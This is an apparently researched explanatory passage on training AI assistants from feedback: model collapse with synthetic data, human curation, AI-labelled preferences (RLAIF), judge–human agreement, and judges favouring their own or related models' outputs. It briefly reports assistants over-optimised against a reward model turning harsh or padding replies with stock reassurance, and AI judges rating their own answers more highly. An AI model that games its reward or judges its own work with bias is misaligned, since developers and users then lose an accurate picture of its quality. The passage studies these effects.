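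Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. Error on held-out text grew from one model to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to it. Replacing the old data with a growing amount of synthetic text still made the models worse, so the benefit came from keeping the old data and not just from having a larger training set.

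They also proved the difference for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If one round of training gives an error of $E$, then after $n$ rounds:

$$E_{\text{replace}}=nE\qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}E$$

After ten rounds, the error is $10E$ if each round's data replace the earlier data and $1.55E$ if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the newest data make up only $1/i$ of the total by round $i$, so their noise shifts the fitted line by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error.

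Accumulation limits the damage but does not remove it. In this example the error can still be 64 per cent higher than after one round, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in an experiment with pictures of faces that accumulation preserved the main differences between people but lost details such as glasses.

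Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. Under one definition, the error must grow without limit, which accumulating data prevents. Under another, losing rare outputs is enough, so the pictures without glasses would count as collapse.

According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's outputs without collapsing if that other model learned only from stable sources. Collapse occurs when unstable sources enter the chain of training. A prompted baseline whose parameters never change would plausibly count as a stable source.

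### When people select the outputs

Human selection stops the models from drifting at random. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each model copies only the replies people choose, the average reward rises towards the highest level the first model could reach, and differences in reward disappear. Replies that people like equally well keep their original proportions. A model could therefore keep several equally good explanations of why bread goes stale but lose every explanation people liked slightly less.

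If some reference data stay in every training set, selection still raises the reward, but the model stays near the reference. This is because when half of the data come from a fixed source, no kind of reply can fall below half of its share in that source. Suppose 5 per cent of replies are very short and raters choose a short reply over a longer one 40 per cent of the time. In the toy model, short replies fall to 1.7 per cent after five rounds of pure copying. With half of the data from the original source, they level off at 4.2 per cent.

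Raters also disagree and make mistakes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the process still converges when raters are noisy and have different tastes. Without reference data, however, a tiny change in their preferences can change where it converges. In the toy model, a trait that raters choose 51 per cent of the time eventually takes over, while one they choose 49 per cent of the time dies out. If half of the data come from the original source, the trait's share ends at 5.1 per cent in the first case and 4.9 per cent in the second. The proof guarantees this kind of stability when the reference share is above $1-1/K$ for $K$ candidates, which is a half for two and three-quarters for four, though less may be enough in practice.

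These results treat people's preferences as fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences move towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough initial advantage can then dominate permanently, because people come to like it more as they see more of it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. Experiments with images and short news texts supported the theory. Raters who read one assistant's replies all day could plausibly come to regard its style as normal, but these experiments did not test real raters.

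Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train partly on each other's outputs. When a model learns only from itself, more human selection always brings it closer to its users' preferences. With two models, more selection can have the opposite effect, because a change in the first model alters the second, whose outputs then help train the first. A large enough share of real data still makes both models stabilize, but not necessarily in line with their users' preferences.

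A small amount of real data also gives weak protection against people who deliberately select bad outputs. In image experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding limited real data did not stop such selection from steering the model.

### Which assumptions fit a loop with human raters?

Most of this theory describes models that imitate earlier outputs, but a loop with raters also uses outputs as examples for people to judge. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitates chosen replies, including any mention of a goblin. In reward model training, the replies are only there to be judged, so if a losing reply mentions a goblin, the reward model learns that raters disliked that reply.

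| Assumption | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| The next model imitates earlier outputs | Yes for supervised fine-tuning on chosen replies, no for reward model training |
| Nobody selects the outputs | No, because raters choose and developers filter |
| People's preferences stay the same | Roughly, over a short project with stable instructions |
| New data replace old data | Usually not, since Anthropic and Meta both kept their earlier comparisons |
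| Each model starts from the last one | Only if the developer continues training the previous policy |
| Part of the data comes from a fixed source | Sometimes, and a KL penalty measured from the original model has a similar effect |

Random model collapse therefore poorly describes a project like Anthropic's in 2022, which restarted every policy from the same model and trained it on a reward model's scores. The results on selection fit better because they use the same Bradley-Terry model of choice as most reward models. They fit best when a developer fine-tunes each new assistant on approved replies from the previous one, as in the loop OpenAI describes for its goblins.

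Keeping old comparisons also doesn't count as keeping original data in these proofs, because old comparisons record what raters thought of earlier replies without making the policy write such replies again. Wolf and colleagues found that policies carried over from round to round lost variety. Restarting from the original model restores that variety, but keeping every comparison does not.

When a loop starts from a prompted model, the original replies come from a language model rather than from people, so the fixed source also has faults. Mixing in those replies would keep a habit near its starting rate of 5 per cent, but removing it would require replies from another source.

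## Can a prompted model replace the raters?

A prompted model can both write responses and judge them. The developer shows it a conversation, two candidate responses and a principle or scoring guide, then trains the reward model on the prompted model's choices instead of a rater's. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The prompted model can take over much of the labelling, especially where a written guide settles most cases. Someone still has to write the guide and check that the model applies it as people would.

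### From a probability to a label

*Constitutional AI* is the first full example of a prompted model replacing raters. It used a language model to compare pairs of replies for harmlessness. The prompt contained the conversation, one principle and the two replies as options (A) and (B), and it stopped just before the answer. One principle asked which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The method took the model's probabilities for the two options and rescaled them to add up to 1.

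Suppose the model gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The reward model's loss for this pair is then:

$$-0.7\,\log P(A\text{ beats }B)-0.3\,\log P(B\text{ beats }A)$$

The loss is smallest when the reward model also gives A a 70 per cent chance, which requires a score gap of about 0.85. If the label were simply "A", the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, even if the choice were doubtful. The graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones, probably because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

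The model picked the right reply more often when it reasoned step by step first. But it usually named the winner in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities it gave the replies close to 0 or 100 per cent. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which capped the target gap between the two replies' scores at 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

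The model labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, judging each by one of 16 principles picked at random. People supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and crowdworkers compared the finished assistants.

Those crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both goals, and it almost never gave evasive refusals. But the setup favoured the AI labels. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, which had taught its assistant to refuse, while the new project's evaluators were told to prefer replies that explained their objections. The result shows how useful it is to change a goal by rewriting a principle instead of collecting new labels. It is weaker evidence that the model judged better than people would have with the same instructions.

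AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation either. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile requests.

### Human and AI labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the first direct comparison of human and model labels. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large label pairs that people had already labeled in existing datasets, then trained one small policy on each set of labels. People then judged the results.

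| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The two policies were equally good at summaries and helpful dialogue. The policy trained on AI labels was clearly better at harmless dialogue, but the human labels were again Anthropic's from 2022, and their known weaknesses may explain much of the gap.

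With the best prompts, the AI labels matched the human ones on 78 per cent of summary comparisons, 69 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 72 per cent of harmlessness comparisons. The summary figure looks slightly better than the agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues reported, but Lee and colleagues counted only summary comparisons on which the human rater was very confident, and those are easier to judge.

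The AI judge's preferences also depended on the order of the replies in the prompt, most strongly in small models. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a reply gets a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.6.

Even a weak judge was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched only 63 per cent of the human choices on summaries, yet people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and had the small judge score each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred this version to the one with a reward model 60 per cent of the time. Scoring the current policy's replies directly avoids relying on a reward model trained on an earlier policy's replies, which removes one source of distribution shift. In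 the helpful dialogue test, the judge was the same model that the policy had started from, and the policy still improved.

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Whether this is a bargain depends on how far the AI judge's preferences differ from people's. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a reply with a source, and the answer is near half. With $n$ human labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is about $0.25/n$. With ten times as many AI labels, which are off by $b$ on average, it is $b^2+0.25/(10n)$. The AI labels therefore give the better estimate only if:

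$$b<\sqrt{\frac{0.225}{n}}$$

The AI judge can be off by up to 4.7 percentage points for a budget of 100 human labels, but by less than half a point for a budget of 10,000. Cheap AI labels are most attractive when the developer could afford very few human labels.

Using more AI labels can still help on tasks with fairly clear definitions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model did as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. When trained on 24,774 AI labels, which cost about a tenth as much as the human set, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained versions.

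AI labels added much less in a project that already had a good reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and tested ways of cleaning them. Filtering a sample with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points.

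This is consistent with the earlier result. Lee and colleagues started from a policy with no preference training, so even rough labels could improve it, while Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that had already learned the easy distinctions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough.

### How close are recent judges to people?

AI judges agree closely with human raters when they have a specific question to answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether replies contained a particular fault described in a scoring guide. They agreed with the AI judge 86.7 per cent of the time and with one another 88.9 per cent of the time.

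The gap between prompted models and human raters is wider for matters of taste and professional judgement. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. Human experts scored 0.72 with one another. GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 with the majority of the experts, mainly because it was too generous. Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for conservative judgements raised this to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

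Predicting one person's choice is harder still. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether a model could predict which product descriptions individual buyers would choose. The model was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the paper concludes that this accuracy is too low for the model to replace human evaluation.

Some comparisons make the AI judge look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared AI ratings of emotional support with the average of two clinically trained experts' ratings. Averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings, so a model can agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with each other, even if it is no better a judge than they are.

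*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a fairer standard. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how closely the model and that annotator agree with the others. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) used it with three annotators and allowed the model a small margin because human labels cost more. A model that beats more than half of the annotators counts as an acceptable replacement. But a model can pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes. If the annotators favor agreeable replies too much, a model with the same bias will score well.

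Combining several AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in AI replies, a majority vote of eight prompted models predicted people's preferences less accurately than one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A developer can have a model label everything and pay people to check the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those labels with a reward model. They train it on all the AI labels, then sort the comparisons by how much higher the reward model scores the reply the AI judge chose.

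If the reward model scores the AI's preferred reply far above the other, the label fits the general pattern and is usually right. Labels are suspect when the reward model prefers the other reply. The software reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement, and people check the remaining suspect ones, starting where the disagreement is next strongest. A new reward model then learns from the corrected labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the process repeats.

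Xu and colleagues report that, on Anthropic's 2022 data and on the Reddit summaries, the final labels were about as accurate as fully human ones and took 6 to 7 per cent of the human work. Policies trained on these labels did better than policies trained on the full human data.

The method is good at finding exceptions but less suited to catching mistakes that the AI judge makes consistently, because the reward model will learn them as part of the pattern. If the judge nearly always prefers long answers, a label that favours a long answer will not look suspicious. Xu and colleagues partly guard against this by having people check a sample, under 0.1 per cent of the data, drawn from the labels that look safest. This check should reveal a judge that has badly misunderstood the task, but it could miss a slight preference.

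### Do judges favour their own text?

A model judging replies from a related model may favor them because they resemble its own writing. Counting how often a model picks its own replies is not enough to show this bias, since a strong model's replies are often better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Better problem solvers were also better judges, and most of their votes for themselves were correct. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, 97 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct. But in the few cases where its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 per cent of the time.

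Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replied that such votes may show only that the judge cannot do the problem. They added a control. For each question that the judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again. If $s(a,b)$ is the judge's probability of choosing $a$ over $b$, real self-preference is the difference:

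$$s(\text{own wrong answer},\,\text{better answer})-s(\text{another model's wrong answer},\,\text{better answer})$$

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54 per cent. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34 per cent, so only 20 points were self-preference. This estimate is rough because the model got only 20 problems wrong. Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured effect. The rest was concentrated in some of the larger models. Chen and colleagues had found that longer reasoning reduced the problem, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with the control in place.

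Newer models still rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

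Ansari and colleagues compare ranks for the same answer, so better quality alone can't explain why a model ranks its own answers highly. But a model would probably also favour another model's answer that reached the same medical conclusions as its own, and this study had no control like Roytburg and colleagues'. Results also vary by judge and task. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own model families, GPT-5 least, while a Qwen judge in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was slightly harsher on its own family.

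The reason a judge chose a wrong answer matters little for training. If the policy and the judge cannot solve the same problem, a bad label enters the data whether or not the judge favours its own text. Bias towards one author alone does less harm in an ordinary comparison, because the same policy wrote both replies and both benefit equally. It does more harm when the replies come from different models, such as when a developer compares the trained policy with a baseline.

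That comparison can mislead even if the judge never sees its own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models, called students, on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 and had both large models judge the results. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of the average. If one judge gives its student 60 per cent and the other gives the same student 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the excess is 10 points, or 20 per cent of the average.

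| How the judge was related to the student's training | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Student imitated the judge's replies | 23.6% |
| Student imitated replies from a model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Student learned from the judge's preferences between replies | 5.2% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' replies. The bias seems to come partly from style, since rewriting the replies in a more neutral style cut it from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent in one test. The bias also depends on the pair of judges, and was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

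The 5.2 per cent figure comes from the setup closest to RLAIF, so the risk in one round seems modest. But a developer who trains and tests with the same judge may mistake the policy's growing resemblance to that judge for progress. Reusing the policy's replies as training examples would add the larger effect of imitation.

### Helping raters instead of replacing them

AI can also help a person judge while leaving the decision to her. Liu and colleagues tested this by having the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, then training a reward model on each set of labels.

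| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good reply needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain without help could be due to chance. The full procedure made a clear difference. It required annotators to search the web when checking facts and to have a model run any code. They could ask an AI assistant for advice but had to make the decision themselves.

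Liu and colleagues did not score the annotators against known answers, so this is indirect evidence that the annotators' judgement improved. The experiment also combined several kinds of help, so the results don't show how much a model-written critique would add on its own. Search may have helped more than the AI assistants did.

AI help can also weaken the human check if raters accept whatever the AI suggests. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' recorded preferences, and the annotators failed to notice. People who miss a reversal of their own choice may also miss a bad recommendation. It seems safer to give raters sources and test results than a finished verdict, and to record their first choice before showing them any advice. This would also separate authorised help from the secret use of chatbots that some contractors described.

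### Where people still decide

People decide what the AI judge should look for. *Constitutional AI* used 16 principles written ad hoc, and recommended that a wider group develop the principles for real products. Lambert says AI feedback has since grown from simple comparisons to rewards based on scoring guides, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers.

Specialists now write many of these guides. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes Alice Chiao, a doctor who trains medical chatbots through the contractor Mercor. She asks them questions based on cases from her career, from both the patient's and the doctor's perspective. Mercor's experts agree on a scoring guide with others in their field and grade the model's replies against it. Chiao steps in when a reply is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

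Mercor's chief executive told Gold that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use "large armies of people" for such work. He has an interest in saying so, but Mercor also says it pays its experts more than $1 million a day. Gold's report does not show how much of the later grading is done by AI judges using the experts' guides. In one example it gives, comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* wrote guides to make a model funnier, but the guides were not enough because people disagree about what is funny.

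Correcting the AI judge also requires human labels. Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce a judge's bias towards related models. Asking the judge to be fair did not help. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples worked best, cutting their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3 when they checked the results against human judgements.

People still take part in final evaluation, including the hands-on testers whose judgement OpenAI promised to give more weight after the GPT-4o update. Developers also need to compare an AI judge with human labels each time they change it, since only that comparison can show whether a newer model agrees with people more closely.
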